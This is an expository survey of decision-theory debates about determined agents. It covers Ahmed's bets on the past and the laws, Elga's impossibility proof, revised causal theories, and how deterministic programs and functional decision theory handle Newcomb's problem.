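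A causal decision theorist might instead deny that determined agents are free in the sense that matters for decision theory, and so refuse to advise Suzie at all. Ahmed answers with laws that fix only probabilities. Suppose that when Suzie raises her hand, there is a 20% chance that the world was in a state Q in the distant past, and that when she lowers it, the chance is 80%. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not. Lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. Raising her hand is $2 better either way, so causal decision theory recommends it. The evidential values are:

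- raising: 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20
- lowering: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = $0.20

This shows that similar cases arise without determinism, but it also weakens the objection. A loss is now likely rather than certain, and someone who raises her hand may win $3 without breaking a law of nature. The case is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and two-boxers have long accepted that they will probably do worse in such cases.

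### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, the agent has to state her view of the laws. In the version in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021), a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic theory D, such as Newtonian mechanics, is true. Her arguments and experiments all support D, and she is almost certain of it. She has only the conclusion left to write, in which she can either endorse D or deny it. She cares only about being right.

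It seems obvious that she should endorse D, but we can test this by again using Lewis's account to work out what would happen under each option.

| | If she endorsed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and she is going to endorse it | Right | Right |
| D is true and she is going to deny it | Wrong | Wrong |
| D is false | Wrong | Right |

In the top row, D and the past determine that she endorses D. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same and a small violation of D would have occurred, so D would have been false and her denial correct. In the middle row, D and the past determine that she denies D. If she had endorsed it, D would have been false, so she is wrong either way. In the bottom row, she does better by denying D, assuming that D would have been false whether she endorsed or denied it, which should hold in nearly all such cases.

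Suppose she gives D a probability of 0.9, and let s be her probability for the top row. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0, then endorsing D is worth s and denying it is worth s + 0.1. If she gave D a probability of 0.999, denying it would still be worth 0.001 more than endorsing it. Denying D is the better option unless she is certain that D is true.

A scientist who followed this advice would have trouble explaining her answer. Schwarz imagines her talking to a colleague who affirmed the theory. She would have to say that she believes the theory too, but that it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she was bound to be wrong whichever answer she gave. She might add that her colleague should thank her, because his answer would also have been wrong if she had affirmed the theory.

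Causal decision theory does not give this advice if the scientist takes "D is true" and "D is false" as her dependency hypotheses. Endorsing D is then worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. Williamson and Sandgren think this is the right way to divide the possibilities, but the approach needs an account of how D could remain true if she did something that D and the past together rule out.

She could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, so that if she had acted differently, D would still have been true but the early universe would have been different. This gives sensible advice about D, but Schwarz shows that the same fault arises for a proposition about the past. Let E be the proposition that the early universe was in a state which, given D, leads to an agent lowering her arm. God has told her that E is true, and she can affirm E by lowering her arm or deny it by raising it. Suppose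 she is going to lower it. If she had raised it instead, E would have been false, so her denial would also have been true. By the same reasoning as before, she should deny E, even though God has told her it is true.

Schwarz adds a case that is also a problem for evidential decision theory. The agent has strong evidence for both D and E, and she affirms their conjunction by lowering her arm or denies it by raising it. Her answer is certain to be correct if she raises her arm, because D and E cannot then both be true, but only very probably correct if she lowers it. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends denying a conjunction that she has excellent reason to believe. This seems less absurd than denying D, since raising her arm would guarantee a true answer. But the case suggests that part of the trouble comes from letting an agent bet on facts that entail which bet she makes.

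### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very broad class can handle both kinds of bet. This counts against a solution causal decision theorists might hope for, a better account of what would have happened otherwise.

The proof covers every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. For an option A and possible worlds w, the formula is:

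U(A) = the sum, over every w, of P_A(w) × v(w)

Here v(w) is how much the agent values w, and P_A(w) is the probability of w on the supposition that she does A. Elga requires only that the probabilities P_A(w) add up to 1 and that P_A(A) = 1. In evidential decision theory, P_A(w) is the agent's probability for w given that she does A. In some causal theories, it is her probability that w would be the case if she did A. Lewis's theory also fits the formula, assuming the same way of supposing acts applies to every decision.

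In both of Elga's cases, an agent can raise her hand or keep it down. D is again a deterministic theory, and she thinks it more likely true than false. H is the proposition that D and the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 together entail that she raises her hand. She is certain that she cannot influence D or H. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but her desires differ.

- In "Betting on the laws", she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping it down. She gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong.
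- In "Newcomb on the past", she gets M if H is true, and a further T if she keeps her hand down. Both amounts are positive. If M is a million and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box.

In the first case, it seems she should raise her hand. In the second, the causal argument for taking both boxes implies that she should keep it down, because doing so leaves her better off by T whether or not H is true.

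The probabilities on each supposition are as follows.

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have been one that leads to her raising it under D, so H is true. If D is true and she keeps her hand down, H must be false.

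The contradiction takes four steps:

1. In "Betting on the laws", raising her hand is worth a, the probability that D is true. Keeping it down is worth d + f, the probability that D is false. For the theory to recommend endorsing D, a must be greater than d + f.
2. In "Newcomb on the past", raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For the theory to recommend keeping it down, Md + T must be greater than M(a + b), which means a + b − d < T/M.
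3. The dominance argument applies whatever the sizes of M and T, so this must hold however small T/M is. Therefore a + b − d cannot be above 0, and a is at most d − b.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give d + f < d − b, so b + f < 0. But b and f are probabilities, and neither can be negative.

Suppose the agent gives D a probability of 0.9, and that this stays the same on the supposition of either act, so a and e are both 0.9. Then H has a probability of at least 0.9 on the supposition that she raises her hand, and at most 0.1 on the supposition that she keeps it down. The theory holds the laws fixed only by letting the past vary with her act.

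If the theory holds the past fixed, H has the same probability h on either supposition. Then a is at most h, because it is part of the probability of H in the top row. Since d equals h, d + f is at least h. Endorsing D can therefore never do better than denying it, however strong the evidence for D.

Elga also proves directly that nobody can hold both H and D fixed if D is more likely true than false. If supposing an act leaves H unchanged, then d = a + b. If it leaves D unchanged, then e = a, and a is the probability of D. Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives 2a + b + f = 1, so a is at most one half.

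The proof does not show which assumption is false. Evidential decision theory accepts D and gives up the dominance argument, while the familiar causal theories keep the dominance argument and deny D. A theory that does not fit the formula could give the intuitive answer in both cases. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, disputes Elga's assumption about how the agent's shared beliefs should enter the two calculations. Elga finds all three assumptions attractive and does not choose between them.

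### Solomon's predetermination problem

Ahmed argues that causal decision theorists cannot leave out the two outcomes that cannot occur. Leaving them out might seem to answer his argument, since only a loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a gain of $1 from Bet 2 would remain, and every theory would recommend Bet 2. But before Suzie decides, she gives P some positive probability. Since she cannot influence P, causal decision theory requires her to use the same probability when she evaluates Bet 1, even though P cannot be true if she takes that bet.

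Solomon (2018), in *Decision: Impossible*, treats this as a separate problem. He allows that the agent's choice may be undetermined, which gives three possible states. P is false in the undetermined state, so Bet 2 loses $10 there.

| | Determined to take Bet 2 | Determined to take Bet 1 | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | | −$10 |

The blank cells stand for impossible combinations, such as taking Bet 1 when the past and the laws entail taking Bet 2. No possible world contains such a combination, so it is unclear what utility it could have. Yet the agent cannot influence which column she is in, and causal decision theory therefore gives each column its full probability in both rows. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the value of Bet 1 is

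0.5 × (undefined) + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1),

which is not a number. The value of Bet 2 is undefined for the same reason, and the theory has no advice to give. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, had already argued that under determinism a deliberating agent tries to estimate two values, one of which is undefined.

The agent can have this problem without believing in determinism. If she assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to either of the first two columns, a blank cell has positive weight. Indeterminism elsewhere in the universe does not help her, because only whether this particular choice is determined matters.

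States that mention the agent's own act cause no problem when nothing outside her control settles the act. In a column headed "I will take Bet 1, though nothing has determined it", the cell for Bet 2 would also be impossible. But taking Bet 2 would make the heading false, so causal decision theory gives that cell a probability of zero. Only predetermination puts an impossible cell in a column that she cannot influence.

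Solomon thinks a rational person could face such a decision, and rejects the comparison with a bet on a contradiction, which no rational person expects to win. People care about many things they will never experience, such as what happens to their property after they die, and someone who cares about moral responsibility may well care whether her choices are determined. The agent in an ordinary version of Newcomb's problem has no such interest, but we could still divide each column of its table according to whether her choice is determined, and blank cells would appear there too. If the value of an option should not depend on how finely we divide the states, the problem affects every choice that might be predetermined.

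The agent could avoid this problem by always assuming that her present choice is not predetermined. This removes the first two columns and the blank cells with them, but she must set aside a possibility for which she may have good evidence. The assumption also does not help Suzie. In the remaining column, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10, so she takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar that she could have avoided losing if determinism is true.

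Solomon favours this solution and supports it by asking how the agent should decide whether to make the assumption. If her choice is not determined, the assumption makes her probabilities more accurate. If her choice is determined regardless of what she thinks, the assumption does no harm. But if it is determined through her thinking, her decision about the assumption is determined as well, so she needs a further decision about how to treat that one, and so on. Solomon concludes that she can stop the regress only by assuming that none of these decisions is determined in this way, which is very close to what he set out to justify.

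Another response is to give the impossible combinations a probability of zero and share out their probability among the others. This conflicts with the reasoning behind two-boxing, which requires the agent to give a state she cannot influence the same probability whichever option she considers. Suppose Anna is certain that her choice is determined. When she considers taking one box, she drops every state in which she is determined to take both and scales up the rest, which together give a 99% probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing, by the same method, $11,000, as in evidential decision theory. She could instead share out the probability so that the chance of a full box stayed the same, and go on taking both boxes. But she could no longer defend this by saying that a state outside her influence keeps its probability whatever she does.

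The last option is to fill in the blank cells. The agent asks what *would* happen if she were determined to take Bet 2 but took Bet 1, rather than what *will* happen if she is determined to take Bet 2 and takes Bet 1. On Lewis's account, she would win $10, and she would lose $10 if she were determined to take Bet 1 but took Bet 2. The completed table has the same values as Billy's original, so Suzie again takes the bet that is sure to lose in a deterministic world. Solomon asks why she should care what would happen in a world she is certain is not her own.

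## Causal theories revised for determined acts

Causal decision theory recommends Bet 1 to Suzie partly because of $10 that she could win only if a law of nature failed. A revised theory should give that $10 no weight in her decision while preserving Anna's reason for taking both boxes. This is difficult because both are reasoning about a past they cannot change.

### Selective causal decision theory

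Sandgren and Williamson keep the causal calculation but leave out results that the agent is certain would break the laws. Their theory, Selective causal decision theory (Selective CDT), has three steps:

1. Pair every option with every dependency hypothesis, and strike out each pair that the agent is certain would involve a violation of the laws.
2. For each option separately, scale up the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses until they add up to 1.
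3. Work out each option's expected utility with these new probabilities, and take the option with the highest.

If S is the proposition that one of the hypotheses struck out for option A is true, the formula is:

U(A) = the sum, over every remaining K, of P(K | not S) × U(K and A)

Simone knows that H and the laws determine that she refuses the bet on the car, so she excludes the combination "accept, and H is true". She would then be certain to lose $10 by accepting and would lose nothing by refusing. Suzie excludes two outcomes, winning $10 on Bet 1 and losing $10 on Bet 2, which leaves Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth $1.

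Anna strikes out no possibilities, because she couldn't infer what the laws make her do from whether the box is full or empty. Two-boxing therefore stays $1,000 ahead. If she were certain that the past and the laws guaranteed a correct prediction, she would strike out both cases in which the predictor is wrong and take one box.

Sandgren and Williamson grant that Simone would win the car if H were true and she accepted, and that she may be able to accept. But they think it would be wishful to accept for the sake of a result that needs different laws. An ordinary believer in determinism, by contrast, thinks many of the results she considers would break a law but does not know which ones, so she weighs them all.

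The method also works for an agent who is unsure whether anything determines her choice. In Solomon's version of the bet, Suzie gives probability 0.5 to being determined to take Bet 2, 0.4 to being determined to take Bet 1, and 0.1 to neither, in which case P is false. Bet 1 loses $1 in both of the cases left to it. Bet 2 keeps the cases with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, which scale up to 5/6 and 1/6:

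5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 10 = −$0.83

Bet 2 is slightly better. If she moved another 0.1 from the second case to the third, Bet 2 would be worth about −$2.14 and she should take Bet 1.

It is less clear how sure the agent must be that a result would break the laws before she strikes it out. Sandgren and Williamson describe an agent who is 99% confident that P's truth determines that she takes one bet and its falsity determines that she takes the other. If striking out requires certainty, she strikes out nothing and takes Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she takes Bet 2, but then a drop in her confidence from 99% to 98.99% could reverse her choice. The standard could also be knowledge. Sandgren and Williamson do not choose between these standards, so the theory's advice is unsettled for anyone who believes in determinism without being certain of it.

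### A coin and a cent

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a bet that causes trouble even for someone certain of determinism. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads, and Suzie has not seen the result. P again means that the past and the laws determine that she lowers her hand. If she raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails.

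Raising her hand would mean that P is false, so she would need heads to win, which has a 40% chance. Lowering it would mean that P is true, so she would need tails, which has a 60% chance. It seems clear that she should lower it.

Kment argues that Selective CDT tells her to raise it, because each act could lawfully lead to either a win or a loss. Striking out particular pairs of acts and states does not change this verdict. Suppose she gives P a probability of 0.5. For raising, she strikes out "P and tails", which leaves a 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, probability of winning. For lowering, she strikes out "not P and tails", which leaves 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Raising has the higher probability of winning whatever probability she gives P.

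She would get the sensible figures, 0.4 and 0.6, if she also divided the heads case by whether P is true. But Selective CDT divides states only as finely as the agent's payoffs require, and if the coin landed heads, P doesn't affect her payoff.

The same feature can change what the theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Anna is certain of determinism, and somebody offers her an extra cent if the distant past determined that she would take one box. Her payoff now depends on that fact, so her dependency hypotheses have to include it. When she considers one-boxing, she excludes every past that determines two-boxing, and the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given the pasts that remain. One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000.01 and two-boxing $11,000, so Selective CDT recommends one-boxing, whereas it recommends two-boxing without the extra cent.

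Sandgren and Williamson accept that the framing of a problem matters. Ahmed had argued that we can redescribe any Newcomb problem as a lottery between a predictor certain to be right and one certain to be wrong, and that theories like theirs would then favour taking one box. They reply that "the predictor is right" is not a dependency hypothesis. This reply answers Ahmed but does not help with the cent, which changes the dependency hypotheses themselves.

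### Assuming that the option is possible

Causal decision theorists often say that an agent should do whatever she expects to cause the best results, but Kment thinks this emphasizes the wrong thing. Suppose the world will improve tomorrow if either you or Mary presses a button today, and Mary is certain to press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it, since the world will improve anyway.

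He therefore asks how well an option would turn out given the facts that the agent's decision does not affect, including the past and the laws of nature. If those facts rule the option out, the question has no answer. So the agent should evaluate each option assuming that those facts are compatible with it.

This produces a mixture of the two standard theories. Let w be the agent's probability that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A, on the assumption that they are compatible with A. Then:

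U(A) = w × (evidential value of A if those facts settle it) + (1 − w) × (causal value of A if they do not)

Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 for both bets and she takes Bet 2, as she would under evidential decision theory. The revised theory also works for the bet with the coin, because P is assumed false when she considers raising her hand and true when she considers lowering it.

Anna's answer depends on how likely she thinks it is that the unaffected facts settle her choice. Call this probability d. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not they settle it, and that she has no idea which option she will take. When she considers one-boxing, she sets aside the cases in which they settle on two-boxing, which have a probability of d/2. This leaves

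w = (d/2) / (1 − d/2) = d / (2 − d),

and two-boxing has the same w. If nothing settles her act, the box is as likely to be full as empty, so the causal values are $500,000 and $501,000. Her options are therefore worth:

- one box: 990,000w + 500,000(1 − w) = 500,000 + 490,000w
- both boxes: 11,000w + 501,000(1 − w) = 501,000 − 490,000w

One-boxing is better when w is above 1/980, which means d is above 2/981, or about 0.2%.

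| Probability that unaffected facts settle her act | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1% | $500,245 | $500,755 |
| 1% | $502,462 | $498,538 |
| 10% | $525,789 | $475,211 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Kment says his theory follows causal decision theory when the agent is certain that her act is undetermined. With these figures, the theory implies that almost anyone less certain than that should take one box. A committed two-boxer will think that saving Suzie a dollar doesn't justify accepting this result. Kment replies that the dominance argument for two-boxing is unsound in such cases anyway, since by the same argument Suzie should take Bet 1.

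The values of Anna's options can also jump abruptly. Suppose she is certain that nothing settles her act, but thinks the past gave her a 99.99% chance of taking whichever option she will take. One-boxing is still worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past settles her act, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment answers that one of the probabilities she relies on also jumps. Given that one-boxing is possible, the chance of a full box is 0.5 if both acts are possible and 0.99 if only one is. This explains where the jump comes from, but anyone who thinks a hundredth of a percent should not matter so much may doubt the assumption that produces it.

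On this theory, the scientist should usually endorse D, the deterministic theory she believes, but Kment describes an exception. She thinks there is a 60% chance that D is true and determines that she denies it, a 10% chance that D is true and determines that she endorses it, and a 30% chance that D is false and her act undetermined. When she considers endorsing D, she sets aside the first case, which leaves D with a probability of 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. When she considers denying it, she sets aside the second, and the probability that D is false is then 0.3/0.9, or a third. She should therefore deny D, even though she thinks it 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Under evidential decision theory, she should endorse D, because in his example her answer is no evidence about whether D is true.

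### Holding the laws fixed

Other philosophers keep the rule of choice but revise Lewis's account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Cian Dorr holds that the laws would have been the same and that the past would have differed all the way back, but only in microscopic detail. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, quotes Dorr's example of Frank, who has spent his career defending a true deterministic theory. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, there would have been an exception to the theory and Frank's whole career would have rested on a mistake, which sounds plainly false.

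On Dorr's account, the scientist should endorse D, because D would have been true whichever answer she gave. Anna still takes both boxes, since the contents of a box are not a microscopic detail. If Suzie raised her hand, the world would have been slightly different in 10 million BC, P would have been false, and Bet 1 would have lost, so she takes Bet 2.

The same difficulty arises when the agent has to bet on the details of the past, as in Schwarz's case of E, the proposition about the early universe. Williamson and Sandgren raise the same objection against Dorr.

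Kment rewords Suzie's bet, with a similar result. The new proposition is that the laws lead from the state the world was actually in yesterday to her lowering her hand. On Dorr's account, the laws and what follows from that particular state would be the same whatever she did, so Bet 1 dominates again.

Dorr could answer that nobody is likely to face such bets and that our judgments about them are unreliable. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, mentions this defence. Williamson and Sandgren reply that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and that causal decision theorists have always been willing to learn from it.

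### Holding both the laws and the past fixed

Williamson and Sandgren want both the laws and the past to stay the same whatever the agent does, and they offer two ways to do this. One allows impossible worlds, which are contradictory descriptions of how things might go. Suppose the past and D together determine that the scientist endorses D. They propose that if she had denied D, the past would have been the same and D would still have been true, even though those facts entail that she endorses it. The contradiction is confined to her act, and everything else goes on much as it would in a possible world.

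The scientist can now use "D is true" and "D is false" as her dependency hypotheses, so she endorses D. Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2014 but was uneasy because it is unclear what value a contradictory outcome has. Williamson and Sandgren assign the value according to the result the agent cares about. In the impossible world where she denies D and D is true, she is wrong, which is enough to settle the value of that outcome.

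Their other method uses only possible worlds and reads the scientist's answer as a claim about this world, the one we are in, so her answer is right or wrong depending on whether this world obeys D. If she had acted differently, D might have failed, but it would still be true that this world obeys D.

Neither method helps Suzie. Both keep P fixed whichever bet she takes, so Bet 1 dominates. The second also has an absurd result for a bet that costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually do not. Someone who rarely gambles thinks she is unlikely to take the bet, so by this method she should expect to win the $100 and therefore take the bet.

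Williamson and Sandgren concede both points and add Selective CDT, which strikes out the impossible winnings. Both revisions are needed, because Selective CDT alone gives the scientist the same answer as ordinary causal decision theory. Together they also give a sensible answer when a physicist tells her that D, if true, determines that she will not endorse it. She then strikes out the outcome in which she endorses D and is right, so she should deny D. Kment objects that the combined theory needs two separate solutions to what look like closely related problems, and it still gives the wrong answer to his bet with the coin.

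Gallow also keeps the laws and the past fixed. He uses a causal model like Sjölander's, in which changing the agent's choice changes only the variables it influences.

Gallow tests his model on an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never fail. Bet a pays $10 if no law ever fails and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if no law ever fails and $11 otherwise. On Lewis's account, a law would have failed if she had chosen differently. So if she takes a, she would have won $11 by taking b, and if she takes b, she would have won nothing by taking a. Bet b therefore looks better either way, even though she is certain that she wins $10 if she takes a and $1 if she takes b. In Gallow's model, her choice has no influence on whether a law fails, so a is worth $10 and b is worth $1. He gets the same values for a similar bet on the initial conditions of the universe.

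Gallow's theory gives up a familiar rule of inference. Suppose Anna is determined to take both boxes. Gallow accepts that if she had taken one, no law would have failed. He also accepts that if she had taken one, the universe would have begun in the same way. The laws and that beginning together entail that she takes both boxes, but he does not let us combine the two statements to conclude that she would have taken both boxes if she had taken one. Most theories do let us combine such statements, so on those theories accepting both leads to that contradiction.

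This method appears to recommend Bet 1 in Suzie's case, because she cannot influence P, and P could be true while she raised her hand if the laws were different. It may give no advice about Schwarz's bet on the conjunction of D and a fact about the early universe, because Gallow requires every combination of values in a correct model to be possible, and there is no possible world where that conjunction is true and she raises her hand to deny it.

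Both approaches avoid Elga's contradiction because they do not fit his formula, which spreads an agent's probability over possible worlds in which she does the act. Williamson and Sandgren add impossible worlds, while Gallow gives up the inferences that would let us combine his separate statements into a description of a single world.

### Changing the supposition with the decision

McNamara thinks the trouble comes from using the same account of what would have happened for every decision. Ordinary speech is more flexible. If Caesar had fought in Korea, it can be right to say that he would have used nuclear weapons or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or Caesar's own.

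In another of McNamara's examples, you decline a bet on heads while a fair coin is in the air, and it lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted, even though the coin landed after you declined. He explains that the question at issue is how the coin landed, and we keep the actual answer to it when we imagine you accepting. But if somebody had tossed a different coin, we could not assume that it would also have landed heads, because the toss would have had a different cause.

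For the scientist, the natural question is whether D is true. If we keep the answer fixed, she should endorse D. For Anna, the question is what the opaque box contains, and she takes both boxes. McNamara thinks Bet 2 is the right answer in Suzie's case, and he holds that his theory gives that answer too.

That verdict depends heavily on which question is at issue. If the question is whether the actual laws hold, then supposing that Suzie raised her hand changes the past and makes P false, so Bet 1 loses. If it is whether P is true, Bet 1 dominates. P settles Suzie's payoff much as the contents of the box settle Anna's, and neither agent can influence what settles her payoff. McNamara therefore needs a reason, other than the verdict he wants, for holding the box's contents fixed but letting P vary.

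Fusco's reply to Elga also lets the agent's probabilities differ between decisions. Fusco compares the laws to a predictor, because the laws and the past predict the agent's act. As the agent leans towards an act, she therefore changes her view of what they predict. Causal values depend on these probabilities, so they shift as she deliberates. An agent who favours raising her hand in "Betting on the laws" and keeping it down in "Newcomb on the past" need not use the same probabilities in both. If they differ, two of the inequalities in Elga's proof involve different probabilities, and the contradiction does not follow.

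This blocks the proof's conclusion. But a theory that always holds the past fixed never ranks endorsing D above denying it, so shifting probabilities alone will not help such a theory. It must also change what it holds fixed when she turns from one decision to the other.

### Keeping the verdict or refusing to give one

Schwarz, who leans towards Bet 1, thinks the bet on the past is too similar to Newcomb's problem to be treated differently. We could turn Newcomb's problem into the bet by making the predictor infallible, then supposing that it bases its forecast on the state of the world in 10 million BC, and finally removing the predictor so that the payoffs depend directly on that state. A two-boxer who wants to treat the bet differently has to say which of these steps changes her answer. McNamara quotes Elga as agreeing that people drawn to the spirit of causal decision theory are under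 some pressure to take Bet 1.

Sandgren and Williamson would change their answer once the agent becomes certain that a better result would break a law. They ask defenders of Bet 1 why it is not wishful to choose an act that could turn out well only under different laws. A defender can answer that Suzie does not hope for different laws and, like a two-boxer, only compares her bet with what the other bet would have paid her. That answer is no weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to accept when she is certain to lose and could have been certain to win.

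Others deny that Suzie has a decision to make. Howard Sobel argued that someone facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently regard both acts as open. Sandgren and Williamson object that his argument would apply to every choice in a deterministic world, since the past and the laws of nature always allow only one act.

Joyce's version is more limited. He holds that whether an agent faces a choice depends on how her decision problem divides the states. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has a choice if the states are "rain" and "no rain", but not if they are of the kind "rain, and the laws determine that she takes the umbrella". She can leave such states out of her problem, but Suzie can't, because her payoffs depend on them. Suzie is therefore engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". Joyce has told McNamara that an agent who is certain of determinism may still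 regard herself as free in general.

It is strange that caring about a fact could take away someone's choice. Sandgren and Williamson add that people in such situations can still use advice. Suppose option A loses $100 in state Q and wins $200 in state R, while option B wins $100 in state P. Q and R each determine that the agent takes A, and P determines that she takes B. Barbara is practically certain that Q holds, and Ian is practically certain that R holds. Barbara should take B and Ian should take A, but on Joyce's view neither is making a decision.

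Another of their cases has three options and three states, and each state rules out a different option. The first option would pay $100 in the state that rules it out and pays nothing in the other two. The second and third options pay $10 in every state that allows them. Selective CDT correctly implies that nobody should take the first option. Joyce could say that each state leaves a real choice between two options, but the agent doesn't know which two, so this doesn't help the agent decide.

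Joyce says that an agent who is confident but not certain of determinism should compare her options on the assumption that it is false. Kment tests this advice with two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who followed Joyce's advice would take the second bet even if she were almost certain of determinism, accepting a near-certain loss of $1,000,000 for a small chance of winning $1. The example also counts against Solomon's advice always to assume that one's present choice is not predetermined.

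In the table, Suzie is certain of determinism. The scientist is confident of D but does not know which answer it determines. Anna faces a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| Theory | Suzie's bet on the past | The scientist's answer | Anna's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's account | Bet 1 | Deny D | Both |
| EDT | Bet 2 | Endorse D | One |
| Selective CDT (Sandgren and Williamson) | Bet 2 | Deny D | Both |
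| Kment | Bet 2 | Usually endorse D | One, unless she is nearly certain that her act is undetermined |
| CDT with Dorr's account | Bet 2 as Ahmed words it | Endorse D | Both |
| Law-abiding CDT (Williamson and Sandgren) | Bet 1 | Endorse D | Both |
| Law-abiding and Selective CDT together | Bet 2 | Endorse D | Both |
| Gallow | Apparently Bet 1 | Endorse D | Both |
| McNamara | Bet 2 | Endorse D | Both |
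| Schwarz | Bet 1 | Tentatively endorse D | Both |
| Joyce | Not a real decision | Depends on how she divides the states | Both |

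## Agents that are deterministic programs

Forecasting a person nearly perfectly would probably require simulating her thoughts, which nobody can do. A computer program is easier to forecast. Suppose a program takes Anna's place at the boxes on Friday, and the predictor has a copy of its code. The predictor can run the copy on Tuesday and see what it does.

### One function, two calls

The LessWrong post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* presents Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code. In the version below, `problem` describes the boxes and the rules, and `agent` is the program that chooses, returning 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both.

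```
function world():
    forecast = agent(problem)      (the predictor's call)
    if forecast = 1: opaque = 1,000,000
    if forecast = 2: opaque = 0

    act = agent(problem)           (the call at the boxes)
    if act = 1: return opaque
    if act = 2: return opaque + 1,000
```

The two calls to `agent` must return the same number, because they run the same deterministic code on the same input and so are in the same state at every step. If `agent` returns 1, `world` returns $1,000,000, and if `agent` returns 2, `world` returns $1,000. The other two payoffs in Newcomb's problem, $0 and $1,001,000, would require the calls to return different numbers.

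This holds only if both calls receive exactly the same input. A program that could read a clock, or remember an earlier call, might return 1 on Tuesday and 2 on Friday and collect $1,001,000. Random numbers can also make the outputs differ. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a deterministic program may decide to toss a coin. Both calls will then make that decision, but the two tosses may land differently.

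Whoever writes `agent` has an easy decision, since a program that returns 1 earns $999,000 more than one that returns 2. Anna faced the same decision on Monday, with a device instead of code. The harder question is how `agent` itself should reason once it is running. If it follows causal decision theory, it treats `opaque` as fixed, calculates that returning 2 pays $1,000 more than returning 1, and returns 2. But when the predictor called `agent` on Tuesday, the same reasoning also returned 2, so the opaque box is empty.

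### What a program could do

*Possibility and Could-ness* anticipates the objection that a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done anything other than what it did. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related difficulty by comparing two agents. Alexei acts on his world from outside, so he can try things and see what happens. Emmy is part of her world, and her actions are "the universe poking itself", so it is unclear what it means for her to choose. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete model of it and look up the results of each act.

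The computer scientist Gary Drescher thinks that choice is a kind of computation. His *Good and Real* sketches computational models of choice that are meant to be compatible with a purely mechanical universe. His later talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), has a simple example. A creature in a deterministic virtual world can step one way and get some fruit or step the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case, prefers the fruit and steps towards it.

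The program and its starting conditions had settled this step from the beginning. Drescher replies that the result is also predetermined when a computer adds a list of numbers, and nobody concludes that the computer isn't really adding. The creature never steps off the cliff, but its reasoning about doing so helps explain why. A creature that moved at random, or did nothing because the future was already settled, would get less fruit.

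This kind of algorithm has a list of acts, labelled as things it could do, and a number for each act, labelled as the payoff it would get. It performs the act with the highest number. Many game-playing programs work roughly this way, whereas a thermostat reacts to the temperature without comparing acts. "Could" here means only that an act is on the list, even if the program is bound to reject it or is unable to do it.

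The labels do not guarantee good decisions. If a programmer swaps the numbers for the fruit and the cliff, the creature will compare its alternatives just as carefully and step off the cliff. Good decisions require the right numbers, but it is hard to say what makes a number right for an act the program never performs. The program always performs the same act on a given input, so running it again will not show what the other acts would have led to.

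Drescher thinks an agent can have a choice about some facts about the past. He defines a predicate that is true of a state of the universe if the laws of physics lead from that state to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If he wants the predicate to have been true of the universe a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand now. Raising it doesn't change or cause the past state, but he thinks he has as much choice about whether the predicate was true then as about whether he raises his hand. On this view, Suzie should take Bet 2 and Anna should take one box. According to a review of *Good and Real*, the book calls this link between an act and an earlier state a subjunctive means-end relation. The reviewer did not find it intuitive on a first reading. Drescher admits in the talk that a convincing case would need a theory of what would be true if one acted differently, and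 that he has not presented one.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) attempts to handle cases that involve predictors and copies of an agent. An agent that follows FDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defines the theory by changing one part of causal decision theory.

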